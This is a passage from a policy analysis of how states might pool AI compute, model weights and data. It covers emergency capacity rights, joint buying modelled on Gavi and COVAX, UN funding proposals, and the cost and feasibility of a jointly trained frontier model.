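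An option also needs the oil ticket's rule against double counting. Otherwise an operator could sell ten governments an option on the same 16,000 chips and collect ten fees. The chips could cover one government's claim at a time, but an American export order or a world shortage of chips would affect all ten at once, and each would get 1,600 chips if they were split equally.

The right to displace users comes closest to the oil companies' obligation. A law could require every large operator to free a tenth of its capacity in a declared emergency. Unlike Euratom's right of option, it would cover capacity that the operator had already sold. At the seven gigafactories, a tenth of the minimum opening capacity would be 22,000 H100-equivalents, or about 47 million chip-hours in 90 days. Because the chips would be spread across seven sites, they would be more useful to hospitals or emergency services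 running finished models than to a laboratory training a large one.

Interrupting a training run does limited damage, because developers regularly save the model and can resume from the last saved version. If they save it every hour, an interruption loses half an hour of work on average, or 8,000 chip-hours on 16,000 chips, and delays the run. Someone who uses a model to answer emergency calls can't wait. The law would therefore need to specify which users have to stop first and who may declare an emergency. It would also have to provide compensation for the users who are stopped, or operators would charge more for every contract that carried the risk.

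Trained models are easier to keep. Training turns chip-hours, which can't be stored, into a file of weights that still works years later. A model with 400 billion parameters, the minimum size for EUROPA, takes up 400 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. It would fit on one ordinary disk and run on a single server with eight H100s. The model would gradually fall behind the frontier, but a ministry that had built a service around it could keep that service running after its cloud company left.

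To stockpile an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the body only has to copy it and check the licence. Abecassis and colleagues note that Meta's licence for its Llama models bars most military uses. They also expect security agencies in the leading AI states to resist the release of more dangerous models, which is a reason to keep copies of current ones. For a closed model, the body would need the developer to deposit the weights with a third party, which would release them if the service stopped. Few developers are likely to agree, since anyone who stole that copy would have the entire product.

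### Pooling data, which keeps

Data needs no operator to keep it usable and costs almost nothing to copy, so it is easy to store but hard to keep exclusive. A government can requisition a chip from whoever took it, but it can never be sure that it has recovered every copy of a dataset.

Abecassis and colleagues suggest pooling specialised data. They argue that most of the data developers use to train frontier models is already public, but the most expensive part is private. Experts produce it by labelling examples, for instance by marking which of two diagnoses is correct. States could share the cost of labelling and cleaning this data, then add their own datasets and those of companies willing to grant a licence or preferential access. This would save money in chemistry or medicine, where every state can use the same answers, but ten states with different tax laws would still need ten sets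 of labelled tax cases.

The Blueprint also mentions federated learning, on which the French computing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol collaborate. Each centre trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes in the weights to the others. The centres combine these changes and repeat the process. They don't share the data itself, though the changes can reveal something about it. Every centre needs enough compute for its share of the training.

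The EU has begun to pool some data. Several member states have joined the Alliance for Language Technologies, a consortium founded in 2024 that collects language data and supports European models. In its Data Union Strategy of November 2025, the European Commission announced "data labs", linked to the AI Factories, to help companies and researchers find and prepare data.

Copyright law limits what such a pool may contain. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, research organisations and cultural heritage institutions may copy works they have lawful access to, analyse them for scientific research, and store the copies securely for that research. Rights holders can't forbid this. Anyone else may copy works for data analysis only if the rights holder has not reserved that right, and may keep the copies only as long as the analysis requires. A publisher can therefore opt out of this second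 rule and sell licences instead. A public research body could not simply pass its archive to a commercial partner.

These permissions apply only in the EU. Japan has a broader exception for machine analysis, so a copy that is lawful there may be unlawful in the EU. A worldwide licence would avoid the problem, provided the publisher owned the rights in every country and the contract covered training, storage and later use of the model.

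Personal data is harder still to stockpile. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a stated purpose for collecting it and a legal basis for using it, and generally forbids keeping it longer than that purpose requires. The regulation gives research more flexibility, with safeguards, but possible future usefulness is a weak purpose. Sending the data to a partner outside the EU requires further protection. The rules can also apply to a model trained on personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that such a model is not always anonymous.

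Supervised access avoids some of these problems by bringing the user to the data. The European Health Data Space, which the EU created by regulation in 2025, will work this way. Researchers and companies will apply to a national authority for a permit to use health records, including for training and testing algorithms. Permit holders will work in a secure computing environment and may take out only results that contain no personal data. Patients can opt out. Most of these rules apply from March 2029.

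Under this arrangement, the authority can end access at any time, which it couldn't do after handing over a copy. But the data can be used only on approved machines, so each environment needs enough accelerators for the work users want to do. A hospital dataset large enough to train a serious medical model is of little use in an environment with eight GPUs. If someone could extract patients' details from the finished model, the developer would have to leave the model in the environment too.

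## Can countries with little compute gain from buying together?

Most countries have neither large AI data centres nor the money to build them. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites a UN agency's count that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub. Several proposals would have such countries buy compute jointly, much as poorer countries have bought vaccines through Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, since 2000. Most of these plans would need donors, unlike the EU's joint procurement, which relies on its members' own budgets.

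Buying together can get poorer countries a better price when operators have spare computing hours, but it helps much less in a shortage. COVAX, the scheme that bought Covid-19 vaccines for much of the world, delivered less than half of what it had planned for 2021, because richer countries had ordered first and the country where its main supplier was based stopped exports.

### How a joint order lowers the price

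A small group of buyers can't push down the world price of compute by buying less, but it can offer an operator a more certain income. An operator pays for its chips whether or not anyone uses them, so the price it needs depends on how many hours it sells:

break-even price = cost of keeping an hour available ÷ share of hours sold

Suppose an hour of compute costs an operator in Nairobi $1.20 to provide. If the operator sells 60% of its hours, it has to charge $2.00 an hour to break even. If a joint buyer's three-year contract raises that share to 90%, it breaks even at $1.33. The two sides could agree on $1.60 and both be better off. But an operator that already sells 95% of its hours breaks even at $1.26, so it gains little from such a contract.

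The seller also saves work, since it negotiates one contract instead of thirty. The buyers can share the computing hours, which helps if a university in one country is busy while a ministry in another has nothing to run.

Gavi has used this kind of bargain to bring in new supply. Its donors set aside $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. Manufacturers promised to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, the donors paid an extra $3.50 for each of the early doses, so manufacturers could quickly recover part of the cost of new factories. The $1.5 billion was enough to top up about 430 million doses.

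A similar promise could persuade a company to build a data centre in Lagos, but it would be less likely to bring in a rival to Nvidia. Gavi got some of its best prices after Indian manufacturers began to compete with the original suppliers. A new chip designer would need years of work and a place in TSMC's production schedule before it could compete.

### Who would buy, and with what money

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" modelled partly on Gavi. This public-private partnership would buy access to advanced models from their developers, or pay for new ones, and offer them to countries that the market serves badly. It could set lower prices for poorer users and negotiate deeper access than developers normally allow. More speculatively, membership might require states to accept safety rules. Several of the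 paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, two likely sellers, but the paper still expresses doubts about the plan, partly because spreading powerful models could also spread dangerous abilities.

The Brazilian research institute ITS Rio proposes applying the Gavi model to compute. In its undated draft, *Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, governments, companies and foundations would pay into a Compute Power Fund, which would pool countries' demand and provide computing power and training through regional hubs. Countries would pay part of the cost, and their share would rise as their economies grew. The draft gives no figure for how much money the fund would need. At a UN forum, ITS Rio's director, Fabro Steibel, described three working groups, according to IGF's *Bridging the Compute Divide A Global Alliance for AI* (2025). One would raise and account for the money,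 another would specify what to buy, and a third would decide who gets it.

ITS Rio also suggests "compute bonds", based on a Gavi method for spending future donations early. If governments promised $100 million a year for ten years, the alliance could borrow about $770 million today at 5% interest and repay investors as the money arrived. This makes sense for vaccines, because a child who needs one can't wait ten years, but it suits chips less well. If a dollar keeps buying about 49% more chip performance each year, $100 million will buy almost five times as much in four years as it does now. Bonds would suit power lines and buildings better, because these last longer.

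The United Nations has gone furthest in costing such a plan. In 2024 the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI recommended a global fund to pay for shared computing and a network of training centres that would also offer compute and data. The Secretary-General followed with a report on financing in July 2025. According to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, the fund would start with $1–3 billion and help a group of countries move from the lowest of five levels of AI capacity to the next within two to four years. Donors, UN bodies and recipients would sit on its steering committee, and independent panels would assess the investments.

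Contributions would be voluntary. One option is for large technology platforms to give 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Even at 0.05%, raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion of transactions.

In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set the target at $3 billion (*Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*). He argued that the spread of AI would also benefit the companies that build it, and welcomed member states' response to his call for a capacity-building network. The money would have to cover skills, data and support for local AI industries as well as compute. A quarter of it would rent about 9,100 H100s for four years at the spring 2026 price of $2.35 per H100-hour. That would be useful for research, but it is only about 0.5% of the capacity OpenAI was using in December 2025.

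Maitri, an Indian proposal from the same summit, has no comparable budget. Saurabh Garg, the Indian official who led its working group, described a platform through which countries could share compute, data and models. He called it voluntary and non-binding, and said each country could adapt it to its needs, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). India is putting more than 38,000 GPUs into its own national programme, but Maitri would not oblige it to give any of them to other countries.

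The compute coalitions that Chatham House suggested in August are even looser. One of its examples, Africa's AI factory initiative, prices its services in local currencies, which could matter as much as a discount. The Nigerian naira lost more than half its value against the dollar between mid-2023 and early 2024, which would have more than doubled the naira cost of a cloud bill priced in dollars. A joint buyer could pay the operator in dollars and charge its members in their own currencies if a donor or development bank covered the exchange-rate losses.

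| Proposal | What countries would get | Money | Who would decide | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Access to advanced models, with training and infrastructure | No figure | A public-private partnership | Research proposal |
| ITS Rio's compute alliance | Compute and training through regional hubs | No figure | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society | Draft |
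| UN capacity network | Expertise, compute and data from linked centres | Voluntary | Participating states and centres | Being formed |
| Global Fund on AI | Skills, data and affordable compute | $3 billion target | Steering committee with donors and recipients | Under UN discussion |
| Maitri | A platform for sharing compute, data and models | No figure | Each country for itself | Concept |
| Compute coalitions | Members' pooled machines and expertise | Depends on members | Members | A few regional programmes |

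*Financing the AI Triad*, an Oxford-led white paper by Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026), compares nine international funds, including Gavi, to find out what makes them work. It recommends that no contributor to an AI fund hold more than 20% of the votes, that donors renew their funding every three to five years, and that the fund keep a year's planned spending in reserve. These lessons come from health, climate and infrastructure, and nobody has yet tested them on an AI fund.

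A joint buyer needs a cash reserve because a late contribution could otherwise force it to miss a payment, and the operator could then give the machines to someone else. Gavi's predecessor, the Children's Vaccine Initiative, failed partly because it couldn't raise enough money.

### What the Geneva meeting left open

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to Camelli and de Mooij's *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The meeting could not have created a joint buyer, because the General Assembly had designed it for discussion without negotiations. Camelli and de Mooij add that it received no new money from the regular UN budget.

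Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the conference ended with a call for an inclusive and collaborative system of AI governance. Chatham House describes a proposed "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would link existing initiatives and let smaller groups of countries move ahead. Neither the call nor the proposal commits anyone to supply compute.

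In the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). EJIL: Talk! describes access to technology as the one recurring theme on which the participants might agree to real commitments, since they were divided over human rights and offered little on security. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for the Global Fund in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

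The fund did not exist when the meeting ended. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said it would not be set up before the new UN session began in September and that it was too early to discuss figures (Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). No government or company appears to have publicly pledged money to it since.

Other initiatives have raised some money. Velasco and colleagues list $400 million for Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies that supports public datasets and open-source tools. African leaders have proposed a $60 billion AI fund, but the proposal doesn't commit anyone to contribute. Microsoft and other companies have announced billions of dollars of investment in Indonesia, Mexico and elsewhere. These investments may bring data centres to those countries, but the companies will own the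 machines and choose the customers.

The AI for Good Global Commission, another UN initiative, includes executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, which are among the main sellers of compute, according to *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The commission started just after the Dialogue. Its task is to expand access and build trust, and it has no regulatory role. A joint buyer could at least use it to ask these companies for capacity and discounts.

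The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027. Camelli and de Mooij want it to produce a framework for shared compute, with regional hubs and a voluntary fund or a system of compute credits. If the Dialogue keeps its present format, governments would have to negotiate the framework elsewhere.

### How COVAX fell short

COVAX had far more money and political attention than any compute alliance has today. Gavi ran it from 2020 with the World Health Organization and the vaccine foundation CEPI. Richer countries could buy through it with their own money, while donors funded vaccines for 92 poorer economies. Its organizers hoped that buying for so many people would give it a strong bargaining position and a wide choice of vaccines.

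COVAX planned to deliver two billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine by the end of 2021, enough to protect about a fifth of the population in participating countries. By September it had cut its forecast to about 1.4 billion. It delivered a little over 900 million by the end of the year, roughly 45% of the original target.

Richer countries had meanwhile signed their own contracts. The United States ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer and BioNTech in July 2020, before the companies had finished testing the vaccine. COVAX reached its first agreement with Pfizer in January 2021, for up to 40 million doses. By then, countries with about a sixth of the world's people had reserved more than half of the doses sold in advance. Many of these countries had also joined COVAX, but they treated it as insurance in case their own orders failed.

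COVAX couldn't order vaccines as early as large buyers because it had to raise the money first. Donors had promised about $2.4 billion for the poorer countries by the end of 2020, but large buyers had begun placing orders that spring. Rich governments could also afford to lose money on a vaccine that didn't work.

COVAX depended heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. In March 2021, as infections rose at home, India stopped most vaccine exports. By mid-May COVAX had delivered about 65 million doses instead of the 170 million it had expected. The Serum Institute did not resume deliveries to COVAX until November.

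Donations from richer countries filled part of the gap but often arrived late. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million donated doses, mostly because they were too close to expiry. Even so, COVAX had delivered almost two billion doses to 146 economies by the time it closed at the end of 2023. Poorer countries got most of what the plan had promised them, but many of their people got it after the worst waves of the disease.

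### Which failures would return with compute

Buying together would do little to move these countries up the queue for compute. AI companies sign contracts for data centres years before they open, while the UN fund has no money to sign any. An alliance that started today would mostly be offered unreserved capacity at the current market price.

The queue for compute might also last longer than the queue for vaccines did. Once most people in rich countries had been vaccinated, those countries needed fewer doses, and supply caught up in 2022. Demand for AI has no such limit, so a compute alliance can't assume that the large buyers will eventually have enough. Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI told the IGF panel that people used its models more when the cost of running them fell, and that OpenAI had too few GPUs.

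An export ban could also return in a different form, because a government can restrict remote access to chips as well as shipments of them. The alliance could spread its contracts across several countries and operators, which COVAX did too little of. This would help if one site lost power or broke a promise, but it would help less if an American order covered every site.

One clear advantage of compute over vaccines is that it can be used remotely. A researcher in Bolivia can use a computer in Spain over the internet, whereas a vaccine dose has to reach a clinic while it is still cold. Steibel pointed out that Brazil already has a partnership to use Spanish supercomputers, and argued that the machines could be located anywhere with enough energy and water. An alliance could start within weeks of finding a seller, without waiting for a data center to be built or connected to the grid.

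Remote delivery doesn't increase the supply of GPU hours, though. When a Kenyan university rents 100 GPUs in Virginia, another customer can't use them. The alliance might find cheaper hours when it is night in the US, since 9 a.m. in Nairobi is 2 a.m. in New York for much of the year. But AI companies can also use quiet periods for their own experiments.

Distance also limits some uses of shared compute. Shaun Seow, who heads the Philanthropy Asia Alliance, told the Indian summit that delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds made it impractical for India and Indonesia to share compute. Such delays are a problem for services that need an immediate response, but they matter little for training a model or for a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer. Laws that require data to stay in the country are often a bigger obstacle, especially for health records. Seow still saw value in combining demand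 to get better prices from cloud companies.

Lau-Schindewolf proposed addressing the shortage by building more data centres everywhere and giving people access to finished AI products as well as hardware. OpenAI already offers some products for free. A free chatbot may well help a farmer more than a GPU-hour would, but the company can change the terms, and a local developer can't use the chatbot to build a model for a language the company ignores.

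Alison O'Beirne, a Canadian official on the same panel, doubted that growth alone would solve the problem. Cloud providers have reasons to serve North America and Western Europe first, and countries without compute fall further behind as demand grows elsewhere. Her argument supports a fund that pays operators to serve poorer countries, but it doesn't show that operators would give the fund a discount while other customers were offering more.

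### Are chips the main shortage?

At the Indian summit, Shikoh Gitau, a Kenyan technology executive, estimated that Africa needed 2.5 million GPU-hours a year for training and research and had about 5% of that. The full amount is surprisingly little. About 285 GPUs running all year would supply it, and JUPITER could do so in less than five days. At $2.35 an hour, it would cost about $6 million.

India could supply the roughly 2.5 million GPU-hours Gitau was asking for with less than 1% of the GPUs in its national programme. Gitau said that the UN Development Programme in Italy had offered 1.5 million hours, and that the African company Cassava planned to install 2,000 GPUs. If they ran continuously, those GPUs would provide 17.5 million hours a year, seven times what she was asking for.

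Her estimate may be far too low for a continent that also wants to run AI services for its people. In the same discussion, she suggested that Kenya might need a 200-megawatt data centre, which could power about 100,000 chips and provide about 350 times the hours in her estimate for all of Africa. The two figures cover different uses, but they are so far apart that a joint buyer could hardly base a long contract on either.

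Gitau considers chips only part of the problem. Nigeria ranks first in her index of demand for compute because of its large online population and busy financial sector, but it does worse on her measure of readiness because its power supply and institutions are weak. She recalled that when she was at the African Development Bank, projects would buy computers and three years later nobody had switched them on. Martin Tisné, the founder of Current AI, warned of data centres that stand mostly unused because there is too little local data and too few useful applications.

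More compute would not fix some of the most obvious failures. Leading speech-recognition systems get fewer than 6% of words wrong in English but more than 60% in Yoruba, according to Gates Foundation figures in Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind*. Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers, but developers need recordings of them and people who can transcribe those recordings accurately before extra GPUs will help much. Ho and colleagues raise a broader concern about their own proposal, doubting that buying access to AI would promote development effectively without a lot of spending on education and infrastructure.

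Low demand can also result from poor access. Elena Estavillo Flores, a former Mexican telecoms regulator, told the IGF panel that start-ups and researchers in Latin America can't develop AI for local needs because they lack compute, which leaves the region with fewer services and less investment. A survey of current demand would miss the projects these groups never started.

A joint buyer has good reason to begin with rented hours instead of a new data centre. Gitau advises African governments to train people, prepare data and find strong uses before they spend heavily on machines. While they did so, the buyer could offer them a few million rented hours, then use the records of who ran out and who left hours unused to decide how much to buy next. If the first order were too large, the buyer would waste a few million dollars but would not be left paying to run an unused data centre.

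## Could pooled compute train a frontier model?

Some richer countries want to train their own model to compete with the best American ones, as well as share rented computing time. Pooling suits this aim because members can share the fixed cost of training.

If the EU's seven gigafactories grew to their planned size and were used only for one training run, they could repeat the largest known run of 2025 in less than a month. But they will probably not reach that size before 2029, when the largest runs are likely to need many times more compute. Catching up would take hundreds of billions of dollars and millions of chips that the United States could refuse to sell.

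### The Blueprint's case

Abecassis and colleagues wrote their Blueprint for "bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some money and compute, but too little to stay at the frontier alone. In their view, such a country has two bad choices if it acts alone. If it relies on American or Chinese models, the supplier can copy its data, worsen the service or cut it off. If it avoids those models, it may fall behind in industry, science and defence. They think following a few months behind is also costly, because the whole economy then runs on weaker models while the leaders spend their profits on the next ones.

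The Blueprint has no fixed list of members, so it has no total for their compute. It relies mostly on machines that did not yet exist in November 2025, chiefly five gigafactories planned to have more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. EuroHPC JU later asked bidders for much less. By its generous unit of measurement, about 13,800 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips would meet the final minimum for a large site, and about 83,000 would be enough for all seven sites. The first gigafactories will not open until roughly mid-2028, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

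Abecassis and colleagues expect the leading training run to cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and the leading cluster to cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. They start from estimates for two xAI models, Grok 4 and Grok 3, and apply past growth rates of 2.4 times a year for runs and 1.9 times for clusters. The results could easily be too low. They note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected runs of $5–10 billion as early as 2026, which is four to nine times their figure for that year. Their estimates for training runs also leave out staff, and each covers a single run, while a developer has to pay for experiments and failed attempts too.

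The Blueprint does not estimate how many people the project would need. Its main evidence on talent is that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left France or Canada years ago and now work in California, so it shows only whom the project might recruit. Citations also favour well-known scientists over the engineers who keep tens of thousands of chips working together. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that Meta has struggled to reach the frontier, despite having plenty of compute, partly because it had too few leading researchers.

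Under the plan, the partnership would have a few core sites, fewer than it had members. Countries could contribute money, machines, data or people, and might receive licensing rights in proportion. Appointed managers would make most decisions without waiting for the members to agree. The founders would still have to settle who holds the finished model. If a central body ran it for everyone, members would depend on that body and its host state. If each member received the weights, it would need its own machines to run them.

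### A European laboratory and an American-led partnership

*Building CERN for AI*, an early 2025 plan from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a laboratory that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. The laboratory should eventually be able to advance the frontier, but it would not have to do so from the start. It would also work on reliability, applications and hardware. One part would fund outside universities and companies, much as the American defence research agency DARPA does. In-house teams would do the work that needs secrecy or close cooperation.

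The laboratory would be a joint undertaking, like EuroHPC JU, and member countries would have ultimate control through a board. Britain, Switzerland and Canada could join the EU states from the start. If the laboratory spent half of €30 billion on machines at MeluXina-AI's price, it could buy about 400,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of what OpenAI was using in December 2025.

Both plans leave the United States out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a US-led partnership between the American government, its allies and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with new licensing institutions. Belfield models the partnership on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies receive technology and access according to what they pay. He thinks training costs will soon exceed what almost any company can afford. His cost estimates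 are in 2023 dollars, and those from the GPT-5 generation onwards are predictions.

| Generation of frontier model | One training run | The cluster it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $10–100 million | $100 million–1 billion |
| GPT-5 | $100 million–1 billion | $1–10 billion |
| GPT-6 | $1–10 billion | $10–100 billion |
| GPT-7 | $10–100 billion | $100 billion–1 trillion |
| GPT-8 | $100 billion–1 trillion | over $1 trillion |

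The GPT names refer to generations of models, not to the particular OpenAI models that later carried them. The Blueprint's figures for 2028 fall in the GPT-6 row. Belfield thinks a training run of about 10²⁹ operations is possible in 2030, using tens of millions of H100-equivalents drawing five gigawatts.

The partnership would begin with a pilot in which governments promised to buy the next generation of chips before it was available, then built one cluster and trained one model. If that went well, they would repeat the process with newer chips every year or two. Chipmakers would eventually sell their best chips to the partnership first, so private developers would have to join it or settle for smaller models.

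A US-led project would largely solve the problem of American export controls, because the government that could refuse the chips would be in charge, but the allies would give up their independence. Forethought's Intelsat-style project would give smaller members votes, but Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions after consulting the others. The clusters would be in the United States, protected by its security services, so an ally that disagreed could leave but could not take its share of the machines.

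Belfield ranks the partnership above both a private project and a purely national one for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, but below both for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement, offered as a contribution to an unsettled debate. He also thinks allies would have some bargaining power if Washington tried to exclude them, since they could start a rival project with Dutch lithography machines, East Asian chip factories and British and Canadian researchers. He doubts they would do so, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence.

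### What the planned machines could train

The second phase of the gigafactory programme would bring the seven sites to at least 600,000 H100-equivalents. The time they would need for one training run is:

days = operations in the run ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per day)

An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so 600,000 H100s could do it in about 24 days.

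The public authorities will control only part of the 600,000 H100-equivalents. If the EU and the host states spend the full €10 billion at €2 per chip-hour, they will buy five billion chip-hours. That is enough to keep about 114,000 H100-equivalents busy for five years, or 19% of the total, with other customers using the rest.

The table compares the two cases. For 2029, it assumes that the largest training runs grow for four years from Grok 4 at one of two rates. The lower rate, 2.5 times a year, is the recent growth in computing power from newly sold chips, and the higher rate, five times a year, is the past trend for the largest models.

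| Training run | All seven sites | Only the hours that the public side buys |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, from 2025 | 24 days | 4 months |
| Largest run in 2029, slower growth | 2.6 years | 14 years |
| Largest run in 2029, faster growth | 42 years | 219 years |

Real runs would probably take longer, because EuroHPC JU's unit overstates the performance of new chips. But the public side could buy more hours if prices fell. Neither changes the result much. The sites could produce a good model by 2025 standards, but they would be far from the frontier by the time they were finished.

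Europe's seven planned gigafactories would also lack a single large site. The largest need only reach 150 megawatts, while Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Colossus 2 had reached about 946 megawatts in September 2026. Noetra, a Japanese initiative with investment from 44 companies and organisations, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin GPUs, according to Brookings. In EuroHPC JU's unit, that would give one developer roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as the 220,000 that all seven gigafactories together must have when they open.

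### One training run across several sites

A group of states could try to make up for small sites by linking them. After each step of training, the chips have to combine their changes to the model's weights before they can start the next. Cables inside a data centre do this very quickly, but the connections between cities are much slower. If the chips wait during the exchange, the run becomes longer by this factor:

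slowdown = 1 + time for one exchange ÷ (steps between exchanges × time per step)

If two sites train a model with 400 billion parameters together, each has to send the other 800 gigabytes whenever they exchange results, at two bytes per parameter. This takes 16 seconds over a connection of 400 gigabits per second. If one training step takes 20 seconds and the sites exchange results after every step, the run takes 1.8 times as long as it would without the exchanges. Exchanging results only every 100 steps makes the run less than 1% longer.

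The only measurement Belfield cites, from a 2022 experiment, is close to the first case. A small model with 1.3 billion parameters took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate sites.

Newer methods come closer to the second case. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a form of federated learning in which the sites combine their copies of the model only once every few hundred steps. They cut communication by a factor of about 500 with almost no loss of quality, though only with very small models. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on three continents. The company reported that the chips spent 83% of the time on useful work, or 96% when all of them were in the United States. At 83%, a run takes about 20% longer than it would without interruptions.

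INTELLECT-1, which was trained on scattered machines, needed about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly one eight-thousandth of Grok 4's training, so it is weak evidence about frontier models. The main uncertainty is quality, because copies of a model that train separately for a long time drift apart, and the combined model may learn less from the same data. But a few large, well-connected sites are easier to coordinate than INTELLECT-1's machines were, and Google trained its largest Gemini model of 2023 across several of its own data centres.

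Some of the work is also easier to split between sites. Developers now spend much of their compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the successful attempts. Separate sites can generate the attempts and send only the results to the site that updates the model's weights.

The number of operators is therefore probably a bigger obstacle than distance. A Google manager can reserve several Google data centres for the same month. The gigafactories will have seven operators, each required only to make its best efforts to free a large block of machines. If each has an 80% chance of doing so on the agreed date, and the chances are independent, there is only a 21% chance that all seven will be ready. States that wanted to train a model across these sites would need a firm right to use all of them during the same weeks. Belfield adds that a model is harder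 to keep secret when several sites hold copies of it.

### Whether to compete at the frontier

In June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its leading models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. In response, Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that allies need their own frontier model almost regardless of cost if the best models bring decisive economic and military advantages and allies can't rely on Washington for access. He estimates that full independence would cost about $500 billion over four years.

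| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments and subsidies to keep public support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented compute and public supercomputers until the new sites open | $25 billion |
| Electricity, power plants and the grid | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents for programming | $3 billion |

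The money would buy about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, equivalent to more than six million H100s. That is at least ten times the final minimum for all seven gigafactories. Leicht warns that his figures are rough. For example, he sets aside $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but the salaries he suggests add up to less than $5 billion over four years. Errors of that size matter little in such a large total, and his list includes costs that the Blueprint leaves out.

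Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, because he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. Members would commit most of their money in advance and lose it if they left. The project would run like a private company, with about 3,000 technical staff, many of them from American laboratories. He hopes for a frontier model within about two years of launch. But he offers the plan both to readers who want to carry it out and to those who will take it as proof that nobody can, and he concludes that in practice none of it will happen.

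Chip supply is the weakest part of the plan. A government that restricts AI models could also stop Nvidia from supplying a foreign rival to American developers. Leicht would respond by threatening to withhold European lithography machines and other supplies, hoping that Nvidia would then lobby Washington to let it keep selling. Brookings advises against this threat because it would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. Timing would also favour the United States, because an American ban could stop the project's next chip delivery, while TSMC could keep making chips for American customers on the lithography machines it already has, at least while it could maintain them.

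Leicht rejects the cheaper aim of staying a few months behind the leaders. He argues that if Washington withholds the best models, a weaker one gives no protection against those who have them, and if it doesn't, importing the best models is cheaper than building a weaker one. This argument doesn't account for interruptions like the one in June. A hospital that lost its American model for a few weeks would be much better off with a slightly older model than with none. It could get that model from a national developer or keep a copy of an open-weight model, for far less than $500 billion. Leicht's argument is more convincing for cyber defence and military uses, where an opponent with a better model could exploit the difference.

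The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* suggests that an EU-led group of middle powers share the costs of frontier research and bet on approaches that need less compute, such as models for robots. The Blueprint makes a similar suggestion, citing DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the leading models for less money. Leicht objects that a laboratory with more chips and more researchers will probably find any better method first. Such a laboratory can test more ideas at once, and it can copy a published breakthrough and run it on more machines. A small group of states might do best with a method that its richer rivals have little commercial reason to pursue, such as one that makes models easier to check but slower.

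*Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary by three guest authors for the London defence institute RUSI, argues for leaving the race for larger models to others. It argues that most uses in factories, hospitals and shipping need only a model near the frontier, and that a country gains more by putting a good model to work in a thousand companies than by spending the same money to train a slightly better one. It recommends that Britain and Canada buy AI systems together, share standards and tests, and exchange experts.

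The gigafactories fit this approach fairly well, since finished models can run at separate sites and much of EuroHPC JU's first purchase will be ready-made services. But states save less by pooling this work than by pooling training, and they would still need someone to supply the models. Brookings points out that Chinese developers give away models close to the frontier, which weakens the commercial reason to spend heavily on another general-purpose model. It proposes that middle powers share some large training runs and concentrate on AI for industry and critical infrastructure, where a customer may refuse a Chinese system at any price. It estimates that this would still require several hundred billion dollars over several years.

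A country could also negotiate with a single superpower for access to its technology. Chatham House considers this the most coherent strategy for many middle powers, because they get the best technology quickly without the cost of developing it. The United Arab Emirates offered capital and energy in exchange for access to advanced American models and a large data centre project. A state that takes this route should get the terms in writing, including the conditions for suspending access, and keep enough experts of its own to be able to leave the arrangement. Chatham House describes the choice as a bet that the superpower will remain willing and able to share, and the suspension in June showed that an American order could cut off allies along with everyone else.

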